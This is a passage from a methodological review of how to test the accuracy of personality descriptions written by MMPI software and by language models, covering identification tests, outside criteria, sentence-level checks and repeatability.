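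The human experiment closest to an identification test of profiles written by language models concerns musical taste. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer. Three models each wrote four profiles of every participant, based on 15 tracks the participant had played often. The researchers instructed the models not to rely too much on the names of artists and songs. Each participant rated how well these 12 profiles, mixed with five written about other people, matched their taste. Participants rated their own profiles higher than the others.

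Listeners may have been able to tell the profiles apart by genre names alone. That is acceptable in a summary of what someone listens to, but it would be a flaw in a test of insight into character. Listeners with narrow tastes rated their own profiles further above strangers' profiles than listeners with broad tastes did. The result of an identification test will similarly depend on who takes part, because an accurate description of a typical person resembles the descriptions of many other people.

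In the Deezer study, profiles written by Llama 3.2 received higher ratings than those by DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they were also the longest on average. All the descriptions in an identification test should therefore come from the same model and be about the same length. The study could easily have included such a test by asking each participant to pick their own profile from five written by one model.

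### Using a second model to do the matching

Someone other than the subject can do the picking in an identification test. In the other half of Carlson's experiment, astrologers received a birth chart and three CPI profiles, and had to pick the profile that belonged to the same person. They had predicted they would be right at least half the time, but were right in 40 of 116 cases (34%). Carlson did draw a conclusion from this half, because the result did not depend on whether people could recognize themselves.

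Language models can do this kind of matching cheaply. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, tested whether information about personality survives when one model turns it into a story and another reads the story. They had questionnaire results for 290 real people on six broad traits, including extraversion and honesty-humility, and on nine narrower scales. The experiment had three steps:

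1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's results into a description of about 1,000 words, adding some facts about their life and appearance.
2. GPT-4.1 played the person described and answered 24 questions about its life story.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and filled in the personality questionnaire as it thought the narrator would.

The scores from the third step correlated .75 on average with the real people's scores on the six traits, ranging from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their two sets of scores correlate at around .89.

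Biographical facts could have given away which description belonged to which story, so Gemini 3 Flash removed them from the descriptions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked that none remained. Three models then tried to match each story to the right description out of five. Each model made 870 choices, three for each person. Claude Haiku was right 79.4% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 79.0%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. By the earlier formula, they recognized the right description in about 74% of cases and guessed in the rest.

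Gemini was right 95.2% of the time. Wigler and colleagues think this is probably because Gemini had also edited the descriptions, and they treat the other two results as the main ones. Gemini may also be better at the task. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a matching model that did not write or edit the texts.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that the stories were true to the real people. If someone had filled in the questionnaire at random, the models would have written a description and a story to fit those answers, and a third model could still have matched them. Wigler and colleagues also compared the stories with real three-minute conversations by 248 of the same people. Models rated both for ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability. The correlations between story and conversation were between .13 and .27 for nine of the features, and lower for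 humor. The paper reports all nine as significant after correction for multiple tests, but in its own table only five meet the corrected threshold of 0.005. These correlations leave at least 93% of the variation in people's conversations unexplained, although three minutes is not long to show one's character.

The study also contains evidence that matching can succeed when descriptions are too favorable. When a model directly scored the descriptions from the first step, people scored half a point higher on honesty-humility and 0.2 points higher on conscientiousness, on a scale from 1 to 5, than they had on their own questionnaires. This hardly affects matching, because raising everyone's score by the same amount preserves the differences between people. A chatbot that made all its users sound more honest than they are could therefore do very well on an identification test, whether a person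 or a model chose the matches.

For descriptions of chatbot users, a second model would be most useful for detecting clues. It could replace the strangers who see only the disclosed facts, and check thousands of sets of descriptions before any user reads one. If it can pick the right description knowing only the user's job and city, the researcher needs to edit the descriptions or find closer matches.

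A second model could also try to match descriptions to conversations, but the conversations must be new, or it could succeed by finding the same details in both. A better test would use half of a user's conversations to write the description and the other half for the matching. The second half would cover different subjects and contain no identifying facts. Success would mean that the description captured something about the user that carried over from one subject to another. That might be only writing style, which can mislead, since people who type in a confident style are not always confident.

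## Comparison with independent evidence about the person

To test whether computer reports were true, psychologists compared them with an outside criterion, meaning evidence about the person gathered independently of the report. An identification test isn't enough because it can show only that a description fits one person better than others.

In these studies, a therapist or someone else who knows the patient usually fills in a checklist without having seen the report. A second rater, who has never met the patient, fills in the same checklist using only the report. The researcher then correlates the two sets of answers. A Barnum statement, such as "the patient worries at times but not to excess", gives the second rater little help in deciding whether to mark anxiety high or low.

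### Therapists and hospital records

In a 1969 master's thesis, B. N. Anderson tested Fowler's system with 28 patients. Their therapists rated them on 12 variables, including impulsivity and motivation for psychotherapy, after ten hours of individual therapy, 30 days of inpatient treatment, or both. Then 24 experts on the MMPI rated the same variables from the test profiles and the computer reports. The experts' ratings had a mean correlation of only .22 with the therapists'. Moreland considered the study one of the best of its kind, but he thought some of the variables, such as the ability to "stay with" feelings, were hard to rate from the MMPI. The low correlation may therefore be partly due to the choice of variables.

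Hedlund, Morgan and Master used hospital records in 1972 to test a modified version of the Mayo program. Two raters read the final summaries of 100 psychiatric inpatients at a military hospital and marked which of 33 symptoms each patient had. A third clinician helped settle disagreements. Compared with these checklists, the program had a false positive rate of 62%.

If that means 62% of the symptoms the program reported were missing from the records, the program looks wrong more often than right. But Gdowski, Lachar and Butkus found in 1980 that clinicians record fewer symptoms in case notes than on a form they complete during the evaluation. Suppose three quarters of the program's claims were true, and the summaries mentioned only half of the symptoms patients had. The records would then support 37.5% of the claims, and the other 62.5% would look false. The timing also matched poorly, because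 patients took the MMPI on admission and the summaries covered their whole stay.

### Chase's reversal

Of these studies, only Linda Chase's 1974 dissertation also collected accuracy ratings of the same reports. Chase had the MMPIs of three patients interpreted in six ways. Experts wrote a narrative about each patient, and several weeks later they rated the same profiles directly on a checklist. Chase also prepared reports from a published cookbook and obtained others from the companies Roche, Caldwell and Behaviordyne.

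The checklist had 59 items that experts had selected as most or least characteristic of people with the three profile types. Three raters from a pool of 21 psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers and psychiatric nurses completed it for each report. Two psychologists who had worked with the patients or studied their histories provided the outside criterion.

Clinicians who knew the patients also rated each report's overall accuracy on a five-point scale. They rated the Roche and Caldwell reports highly and Behaviordyne's poorly. But on the checklists, Behaviordyne's reports agreed best with the outside criterion. Raters had complained about Behaviordyne's English and praised Caldwell's, so their accuracy ratings probably reflected the writing as well as the content. Moreland concluded that the results of most customer satisfaction studies deserve skepticism.

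Three patients are too few to establish which company had the best system. But a buyer who relied on the clinicians' ratings would not have known that the evidence about these patients favored the product the clinicians liked least. People could likewise prefer the less accurate of two language models because of its writing style.

Chase also measured how much information is lost when experts put their judgments into prose. The experts' direct checklist ratings correlated .45 with the outside criterion. When other raters completed the checklist from those experts' written narratives, the correlation was .32. The share of variation explained fell from 20% to 10%, so about half was lost between the expert's judgment and the reader's understanding. A study of a language model's numerical trait scores may therefore overestimate how much readers learn from its written descriptions.

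### Stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy

A report can agree with an outside criterion just by describing the typical patient. Most therapy patients are more anxious than violent, so a report of high anxiety and low violence will correlate with the therapist's ratings of almost any of them. Halbower had found that, for the clinic's most common profile type, a description of the average patient did almost as well as the cookbook.

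C. A. Crumpton tried to rule this out in a 1974 dissertation on nine patients in private therapy. After four sessions, each therapist sorted a set of statements by how well they described the patient. Two recently graduated psychologists and a graduate student did the same using only reports from Roche, Caldwell and a third company. Their descriptions correlated with the therapists' in the .50s, much higher than the correlations Anderson found. Crumpton also had the report raters describe a typical patient, and these descriptions correlated only .22 with one another. Moreland took this as evidence that shared stereotypes had not greatly affected the results.

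But Crumpton checked only the readers' assumptions. The reports could still have contained the stereotype, and five of the nine patients had very similar profiles and received very similar interpretations. As a more direct check, Moreland suggested correlating the descriptions of the typical patient with the therapists' descriptions of the real patients. If those correlations had averaged .45, compared with .55 for the reports, most of the reports' apparent accuracy could have been achieved without testing the patients.

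Moreland included a comparison with the "stereotypical patient" in his 1983 study. He selected 70 of 1,186 MMPI profiles, 14 from each of five types. Experienced clinicians who were unfamiliar with the MMPI read reports from Roche's system or Lachar's and rated the patients. Their ratings correlated .36 on average with ratings that other clinicians had made when the patients took the test. He does not report in his 1991 review how closely the stereotypical patient matched those clinicians' ratings, so part of the .36 may come from the stereotype.

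In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed how to separate these sources of agreement. Stereotype accuracy is how well a judge knows the average level of each trait in a group. Differential accuracy is how well the judge knows which people are above or below that average on each trait. Cronbach also separated errors of overall level, such as scoring everyone too high.

Suppose a therapist rates three patients from 1 to 9 on worry, anger and recklessness, and a second rater does so from their reports.

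| Patient | Trait | Therapist | From the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worry | 9 | 7 |
| A | Anger | 4 | 6 |
| A | Recklessness | 2 | 2 |
| B | Worry | 8 | 8 |
| B | Anger | 6 | 4 |
| B | Recklessness | 1 | 3 |
| C | Worry | 7 | 9 |
| C | Anger | 5 | 5 |
| C | Recklessness | 3 | 1 |

If the researcher correlates the two sets of ratings separately for each patient, the results are .84, .84 and 1.00, an average of .89, and the reports look excellent by this measure. If the researcher instead correlates the ratings across patients, one trait at a time, the result is −1 for every trait. Patient A, for example, worries most according to the therapist and least according to the reports.

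The contradiction comes from the averages. Both raters give the group a mean of 8 for worry, 5 for anger and 2 for recklessness, so stereotype accuracy is perfect. After subtracting those means, the therapist's ratings of patient A are +1, −1 and 0, while the ratings from the report are −1, +1 and 0, so differential accuracy is as bad as it can be.

Researchers can also detect this by deliberately comparing each report with ratings of the wrong patients. In the example, each report correlates .97 on average with the therapist's ratings of the other two patients, compared with .89 for the right one. Subtracting .97 from .89 applies the idea of discriminating accuracy to ratings and gives a negative result, −.08.

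### Reports that made readers less accurate

An outside criterion can also show whether a report helps someone who already has the test scores. In *The utility of computer versus clinician-authored assessments* (Epstein and Rotunda, 2000), 155 psychologists in independent practice assessed a patient from one of four packets: a revised MMPI profile alone, the profile with demographic information, or both of these with either a computer report or a clinician's report. The researchers compared the psychologists' assessments with symptom ratings by staff at the hospital where the patient had stayed.

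Psychologists with the clinician's report matched the staff's ratings best. Those with the computer report were typically inaccurate. When the profile was ambiguous and did not seem to fit the patient's diagnosis, the computer-report group was less accurate than psychologists who had no report.

The comparison between the two reports may be unfair, because a clinician can draw on more than test scores. But the psychologists without a report had the same profile as those with the computer report, so the harm must have come from the report itself. A likely explanation is that psychologists with only the ambiguous profile stayed cautious, while the computer report gave the others one definite interpretation, which was wrong. Matarazzo's proposal to restrict computer reports to qualified users might not have prevented this, because these readers were practicing psychologists.

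### Trait scores from conversations and diaries

Language models can score traits on the same scale as a questionnaire, so researchers no longer need a second rater to turn prose into numbers. Most of these studies correlate the scores across people, one trait at a time, so describing everyone as the typical person does not raise a model's correlation.

An early example is Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, in which 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then completed a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits. The chatbot's scores had a mean correlation of .443 with the questionnaire when the researchers had told it to secretly assess the user's personality, .218 when they had told it to get to know the user, and .117 when they had told it only to be a helpful assistant.

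The last figure is the most relevant to a chatbot that builds a profile from ordinary use. It corresponds to just over 1% of the variation in questionnaire scores. However, fifteen messages is a small sample, and a stored profile may draw on hundreds of conversations.

More text does not guarantee better scores. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Of the 555 people interviewed, 518 had usable results on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation between any of the three models' scores and the questionnaire was .25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded .15. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait, a crude measure that would have lowered the correlations even for a perfect judge.

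The same study shows why the choice of measure matters. GPT-4.1 Mini's scores for openness were within one category of the questionnaire's for 90% of people. But most people score near the middle of the scale, so a model can often be nearly right without using any information about the individual. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was below .06 for every trait.

The strongest recent results come from diaries and recorded thoughts. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models scored the Big Five traits from streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in another. The models' average scores agreed with self-reports better than single models' scores did, and at least as well as friends' ratings typically do. The scores also predicted daily behavior and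 mental health outcomes.

According to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind*, the study of more than 160 people did not compare AI's judgments with those of friends or family. The announcement still suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. That comparison relies on earlier research and on agreement with what people say about themselves. If a man thinks he is generous and his friends rightly disagree, a model that repeats his opinion will score higher than they do.

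*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a better criterion. In the study, 108 people each recorded about 15 one-minute diaries describing the most significant event of the day. Six models, including GPT-5, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, and the researchers averaged the scores. Participants also rated themselves daily on 81 items. Doctoral trainees in clinical psychology had interviewed them before the diaries began.

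The models' scores had a mean correlation of .42 with the daily self-ratings, ranging from .32 to .61. Each score also correlated more strongly with the matching self-rating than with the other four, so the scores reflected more than general distress. Their mean correlation with an ordinary questionnaire that participants completed at the start was only .28, and some scores correlated more strongly with a different trait on it than with the matching one.

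Agreement with the interviews was good for negative emotion (.54), weaker for impulsive behavior (.32) and social withdrawal (.28), and below .15 for antagonism and excessive rigidity. The score for impulsive behavior correlated more strongly with the interviewers' ratings of negative emotion (.50) than with their ratings of impulsive behavior, so the differences it showed between people partly reflected how distressed they were. Participants' own daily ratings of antagonism and rigidity also failed to match the interviews, so the interviews may be a poor criterion for those two traits.

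The models' scores for antagonism reflected less narcissism and impulsiveness than the self-ratings did. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't mention such behavior when they talk about their day, but admit it on a questionnaire. Someone using a chatbot for work or advice has even less reason to bring it up.

### High accuracy with little individual information

Some impressive results for language models come from measures that reward knowledge of the average person. A "digital twin" is a model that has data about a real person and answers questions as that person would. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies in which participants and their twins answered the same questions. Each twin had the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Accuracy was one minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the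 scale's range. For example, if a person answers 5 and the twin answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, the accuracy is 0.833.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all the person's data | 0.748 | 0.197 |

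The model's accuracy was 0.748 with over 500 of a person's answers and 0.734 with no information about the person, a difference of only 0.014. The correlation across people rose from .145 with demographic facts alone to .197 with the full data. The twins therefore had some differential accuracy, but much of it came from facts such as age, sex and political party.

In 2024, Park and colleagues built models of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team correlated answers across questions for each person, as in the first calculation for the three patients above. If nearly everyone agrees with some questions and disagrees with others, a model can score well on that measure without distinguishing one person from another.

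The demographic result also matters for interpreting correlations across people, which rule out a single stereotype applied to everyone but not stereotypes of groups. If women in a sample report more anxiety than men, a model can get a positive correlation by inferring each user's sex and scoring women higher. Peters and colleagues found similar correlations within most of the demographic groups they examined, which suggests that no single characteristic explained their result. A stricter test would compare the model's scores with those from a second copy given only demographic facts, as in the harder version of the blind comparison.

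Yes-or-no trait judgments have a similar problem. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on several sets of texts, including Facebook posts by people who had taken a personality test. About 70% of those people counted as open to experience, so a program that labeled everyone open would be about 70% accurate. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for people with and without the trait, which here would be 100% and 0%.

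Models can also reproduce relationships between traits without being accurate about individuals. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 personality questions and asked them to predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. The pattern of correlations between scales in the predictions closely matched the real pattern, with an *R*² above .88. This figure describes the group, so a model could achieve it with invented people whose traits correlated in the right way.

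The models also exaggerated those relationships. For Gemini 2.5, the slope was 1.42, so two scales with a real correlation of .30 would correlate at about .43 in its predictions. Liu and colleagues argue that the models remove the random error in people's answers, and the models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals best. Still, a chatbot that overestimates how closely traits go together may infer one from another too readily. For example, it might conclude from a nurse's anxiety that she also copes badly with stress.

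### Whether self-report is a fair criterion

Most of these studies use a questionnaire that people complete about themselves. Agreement with that questionnaire is the right test if the aim is to replace it, but it is a weak test of a model's insight into a person if the model has read the person's own account. A user who writes "I'm hopelessly disorganized" will probably give the same answer on the questionnaire, so the model can match that answer by repeating what the user wrote.

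The correlations that Peters and colleagues found fit this explanation, because they were highest when the chatbot steered the conversation toward personality, which gave users the most opportunity to describe themselves. Matšenas and colleagues, whose correlations of .38 to .58 also came from guided conversations, acknowledge that validation against self-report is "inherently circular". *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that models fine-tuned for the task agreed with self-reports better than general-purpose ones. But a model trained to predict self-reports also learns to predict people's mistakes about themselves, so training can make the validation more circular.

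Ratings by people who know the user would provide a more independent test. Ringwald and colleagues cite reviews in which self-ratings of psychological problems correlated .43 to .45 with ratings by others. Suppose a model's scores correlate .42 with self-ratings and contain no information about users beyond how they see themselves. The scores should then correlate about .42 × .44, or .18, with other people's ratings. A correlation of .30 would mean that the scores contain information the questionnaire did not capture.

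One study, by Derner and others, did collect ratings from partners. Its 155 Czech participants wrote four short texts, including a cover letter and an apology, and completed a personality questionnaire. Their partners completed one about them. Di Cursi and colleagues, who review the study, report that the partners and two outside raters consistently judged personality better than GPT-4 did. The outside raters are the fairer comparison, since partners know far more about the participants than four short texts can reveal. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the study would be worth repeating with a current one.

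People are less likely to deceive themselves about the facts of their lives than about their traits. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a model inferred such facts from the real ChatGPT histories of 212 people in India. It scored 0.78 for education, 0.54 for age and 0.52 for voting preference on weighted F1, a measure that combines how often a model's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. These scores depend partly on how common each answer is among the users. If 80% of users had a degree, a model that always guessed "degree" would score 0.71. Users may also state their education outright, in which case a correct answer shows only that the model read it.

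### Moreland's reasons for giving up

After his 1983 study, Moreland decided that many of the problems with outside criteria were insurmountable in practice. The second rater was one problem, because agreement between raters who read the same report was generally in the .50s. Raters complained that words such as "mild" and "often" were hard to turn into numbers, and one ignored the narrative and used only the list of notable test answers printed with it. The criterion was also poor, because Moreland had used data collected for other purposes, with no measure of its reliability and with some variables that were hard to rate from the MMPI.

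Language models largely solve the problem of the second rater. A researcher can have several models read the same description, give them all the same definition of "mild", and average their ratings. As in matching tests, the model that wrote the description should not be one of the raters. The criterion is also easier to collect than it was. Chatbot users don't usually have a therapist who has spent hours assessing them, but most can send a short questionnaire to a partner or colleague who knows them well.

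Moreland's most serious objection was that none of the studies had tested an entire report system. Hedlund and colleagues left out 36% of the statements in a program that had only 59. A 59-item checklist such as Chase's could cover an even smaller share of Caldwell's far larger library. This problem is worse for language models, which have no fixed library of statements. A researcher who asks a model to score five traits can compare every score with a criterion, but learns little about what the model would write when a user asks what kind of person they are.

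So Moreland's verdict no longer holds for trait scores, but it still applies to free descriptions. If a chatbot tells the nurse that she looks after others to avoid thinking about herself, her colleagues can confirm that she looks after others. But no standard questionnaire for colleagues covers her reason, and they may not know it.

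## Checking reports statement by statement and for repeatability

A free description of a person makes many claims, and no standard questionnaire covers them all. Researchers can still test the description by splitting it into sentences and checking each against what they know about the person. This takes far longer than collecting an overall rating, but it can show which sentences are wrong and which are right only because they fit almost everyone.

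An overall rating can hide differences in accuracy between a report's statements. In 1976 Adams and Shore had clinicians rate every paragraph of Lachar's MMPI reports on a six-point scale. According to Moreland, paragraphs that made specific predictions or recommended a treatment usually got extreme ratings, while ratings of general statements were more evenly spread. Suppose one report has two specific paragraphs, rated 6 and 1, and another has two vague ones, rated 3 and 4. Both reports average 3.5, but only the first has a paragraph the clinician found very accurate and another with an obvious error to fix.

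### Labels and known probabilities

Raters who are given a label for uninformative sentences may still rarely use it. In Lushene and Gilberstadt's 1972 Veterans Administration evaluation, raters seldom chose "base rate" or "irrelevant". Moreland thought they should have been allowed to mark every label that applied, so that they could rate a sentence as both correct and redundant.

Lushene and Gilberstadt then rewrote every statement that raters had called accurate less than 60% of the time, and tested the revised system the same way. Moreland praised the second test, but the 60% rule ignores base rates. A statement that is true of 90% of patients will pass even if it is given to patients at random. A statement about a symptom that 10% of patients have will fail if it is right for 55% of those who receive it, even though that is more than five times the rate for randomly chosen patients.

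Lachar's program for children avoids this problem because Lachar based its rules on how often each statement was true at each score. Tantrums, for example, became more common as Delinquency scores rose, but not steadily. In the four bands from 60 to 99, clinicians reported tantrums in 42%, 40%, 38% and 44% of children, close to the base rate of 43%, so a score in that range is almost useless for predicting them. The program prints its sentence about tantrums when the score is above 99, and the sentence is right about two thirds of the time. Scores below 60 are just as informative, since tantrums are 25 percentage points rarer among those children than in the whole sample, but the program has no sentence for those scores.

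Without checking individual descriptions, a researcher can count how often a language model makes a claim across many users and compare that with how common the trait is among them. If a model calls 70% of its users introverted and 40% are introverted according to a good questionnaire, the model must be wrong about at least 30% of all users.

### Seven systems at Walter Reed

Eyde and colleagues ran a much larger sentence-level study at Walter Reed Army Medical Center. They obtained reports on 28 servicemen from seven commercial MMPI systems, half the number on the market in 1985, and numbered every sentence. Thirteen Army psychologists rated the reports, but one set of ratings was lost in the mail.

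Each psychologist read the man's case history or, for healthy soldiers, a background questionnaire, and then gave every sentence in the report one of five ratings: too little information to judge, general or repetitive, inaccurate, somewhat accurate, or accurate. All the psychologists rated reports on the same four men. Two were patients with high scores on Depression and on Psychasthenia, a scale for anxiety and obsessive worry, and two were soldiers with normal profiles. The reports on these four men contained 1,653 sentences. Each psychologist also rated reports on two more patients whom nobody else rated.

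Eyde and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if the psychologist could judge it and did not find it general or repetitive, and if it was not about how frankly the man had answered the test. For the two patients whom everyone rated, a median of 67% of a report's sentences were relevant. Of these, the medians were 35% accurate, 42% somewhat accurate and 19% inaccurate. For the healthy soldiers, only 25% of sentences were relevant, mainly because the psychologists had too little information to judge half of them.

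The next table gives medians for the 24 patients whom only one psychologist rated. The last column gives each system's median rank for overall accuracy, which the psychologists assigned after rating all their cases.

| System | Sentences per report | General or repetitive | Relevant | Accurate, of relevant | Inaccurate, of relevant | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Report | 30.5 | 7% | 64% | 40% | 8% | 1 |
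| Caldwell Report | 62.5 | 8% | 52% | 34% | 12% | 3 |
| WPS Test Report (Lachar) | 31 | 20% | 54% | 40% | 13% | 3.5 |
| NCS FASTTEST | 50 | 7% | 60% | 24% | 17% | 4 |
| Applied Innovations | 70 | 4% | 60% | 22% | 33% | 5 |
| Morris-Tomlinson | 16 | 12% | 57% | 33% | 9% | 6 |
| Behaviordyne | 187 | 20% | 45% | 22% | 32% | 7 |

The overall ranks mostly follow the sentence ratings, but the Morris-Tomlinson system is an exception. It had a smaller share of inaccurate sentences than any system except the Minnesota Report, yet it ranked below Applied Innovations, a third of whose relevant sentences were inaccurate. This is probably because a report of 16 sentences leaves a lot out, and psychologists who had to give one rank for accuracy may have marked it down for that.

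A typical Behaviordyne report was long enough to contain more accurate sentences than any other company's, although it contained more inaccurate sentences than accurate ones. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 19 accurate and 27 inaccurate sentences, compared with eight and two in a Minnesota Report. The length of its reports may help explain why Behaviordyne did best in Chase's small study, where raters filled in a checklist from each report, since a long report gives raters information on more of the items.

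Applied Innovations did badly on patients but had the highest share of accurate sentences for the two healthy soldiers, 50%. An overall rating would have hidden that contrast. But its reports on those soldiers had only 13 and 23 sentences, about a quarter of them relevant, so the 50% is based on a handful of sentences.

The study had no bogus reports, because Eyde and colleagues thought the psychologists already had too much to read, so a sentence the psychologists rated accurate could have been true of most patients. The "general or repetitive" rating gave some protection against this, but it combined two faults and relied on each psychologist's sense of what was common. The reports also carried their companies' names, and familiarity may have helped the Minnesota Report come first. Of the 11 psychologists who described their experience, five had used it, more than had used any other system.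 The case histories were existing hospital records, some written months after the test.

### Agreement between raters

Before rating the next system, each psychologist also rated the overall accuracy of the reports on a three-point scale. For three of the four men whom everyone rated, the typical correlation between two psychologists' ratings was .44 to .49, and for the fourth it was only .16. Averages across all 12 psychologists were much more reliable, at .70 to .92. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

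*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at .49, five raters are enough for a reliability of .80. With *r* at .16, it takes 21.

These figures are for overall ratings, but the psychologists also differed widely in how they judged individual sentences. For the two patients with high scores, one psychologist rated a median of 8% of the relevant sentences accurate and another rated 54% accurate, although both had read the same reports and case histories. The share of sentences they considered relevant ranged from 36% to 81%.

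Psychologists who were strict with the shared patients tended to be strict with other patients too, so the differences in accuracy between profile types may be mostly differences between raters. Only one psychologist rated the reports on men whose only high score was Hypochondriasis, and he or she judged 10% of the relevant sentences accurate, compared with 8% for the shared patients. The psychologist who rated the profile type with the most accurate reports judged 69% accurate, compared with 54% for the shared patients.

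Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share. All 11 psychologists who listed their reference books used Lachar's manual. If the manual was wrong about a profile, they could have agreed with one another and with a report that made the same mistake.

### Nearly identical profiles and repeated runs

Similar evidence should also produce similar reports. Moreland prints two interpretations from Lachar's MMPI system for patients whose scores fall in the same ranges on every scale except Hysteria. Both patients score above 69 on Depression, but only the first scores above 69 on Hysteria. The first report describes an immature, dependent person with little insight and little real motivation to seek help, and gives a poor prognosis. The second describes someone depressed, worried and pessimistic, probably in reaction to events, and adds that such people often respond well to treatment.

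A single point on one scale can separate these patients. If two administrations of that scale correlated at .80, chance errors in a score would have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 4.5 points. A patient near the cutoff could therefore take the test twice and get different prognoses without having changed.

Programs with fixed rules print the same report whenever they receive the same scores. A language model may not, because it usually chooses words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that repeated runs agree almost perfectly at a temperature of zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing repeatability even at that setting, since tiny numerical differences and unannounced updates to the model can also change its output.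 It also recommends testing with reworded instructions. If results change substantially when answer options are labeled with numbers instead of letters, they depend more on the wording than on the trait being measured.

For a language model's description of a user, a repeatability test could have three parts:

1. Give the model the same conversations and the same request in a new run.
2. Keep the conversations but reword the request, for example from "What kind of person am I?" to "Describe my character."
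3. Keep the request but reword or reorder parts of the conversations without changing any facts.

The third part is the closest equivalent to Moreland's two profiles. After each part, a person or another model counts how many claims in one description recur in the other, even if the wording differs. This overlap needs to be compared with the overlap between descriptions of different users, because generic claims recur for everybody. If two descriptions of the same user share 70% of their claims and descriptions of different users share 55%, only 15 percentage points of the overlap are specific to the user.

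A claim that doesn't recur isn't necessarily unstable, because a model may mention a user's patience in one run and a different trait, also accurately, in the next. But if the second description calls the user impatient, at least one of the two is wrong. Researchers can find such reversals by asking the model about the same list of traits in every run.

High repeatability is no evidence of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini score the Big Five traits from the same interviews three times. The scores agreed closely, with reliabilities from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. Yet in a test that varied the length of the interview text, the same model's conscientiousness scores correlated with the questionnaire at .21 at best. A program that gave everyone Forer's sketch would be perfectly repeatable too. Low repeatability is more informative, because a description that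 changes from run to run can't be a reliable account of someone who hasn't changed. Each new version of a model needs its own repeatability test.

### Unsupported claims in MirageBench

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) checked language models' claims about users one at a time. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, hobbies and living situation, but the model sees only three facts in the person's own words. One of these people is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee.

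Twelve models each performed six tasks for every persona, producing 10,800 responses. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, extracted 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels. A *grounded* claim restates a disclosed fact, and a *reasonable* claim goes one common-sense step further. A *stereotype* relies on assumptions about a group, and a *fabricated* claim has no basis in the evidence. Sun and colleagues counted stereotypes and fabricated claims as over-inference.

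Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were unsupported, with an average of 41.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the highest. On average, only 26% of claims were grounded. Fabrication (31%) was about three times as common as stereotyping (10.5%). The task mattered more than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
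| Describe the user's home | 15% | 27% | 20% | 38% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22% | 38% | 9% | 31% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26% | 35% | 10% | 29% |
| Write a dating profile | 34% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40% | 33% | 9% | 18% |

The main reason not to apply the 42% to ordinary use is that these tasks invite guessing. Someone who asks a chatbot what it thinks their apartment looks like is asking for a guess, and the models were also told to be "specific and personalized". The judge could not treat the request as evidence, so when a user asked for a weekend itinerary, it counted the claim that the user was planning a trip as fabricated. The question about stress is closest to what people ask when they want a description of themselves, and the rate for that question was 40%.

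In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked each model to list what it could reasonably infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. They conclude that models can recognize unwarranted inferences and make them anyway. But a claim can be unsupported without being incorrect, so the rates from the two tests are not directly comparable. Asking for reasonable inferences also gave the models a reason to be cautious.

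A human annotator checked the judge on 400 claims, 100 for each label, without seeing its decisions. The annotator and the judge agreed on whether a claim was supported 95% of the time. The annotator considered 14 of the 100 "reasonable" claims unsupported and six of the 200 "stereotype" and "fabricated" claims supported. Applying those proportions to all the claims raises the average rate of unsupported claims from 41.6% to about 46%. That estimate depends on one person's judgment, and no second model repeated the judging.

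The rate was 37% for personas who defied stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights, and 45% for those who fitted them. The models never received the full profiles, so this difference should come from the three disclosed facts. Unusual facts may make a model rely less on stereotypes, or may give it more to write about.

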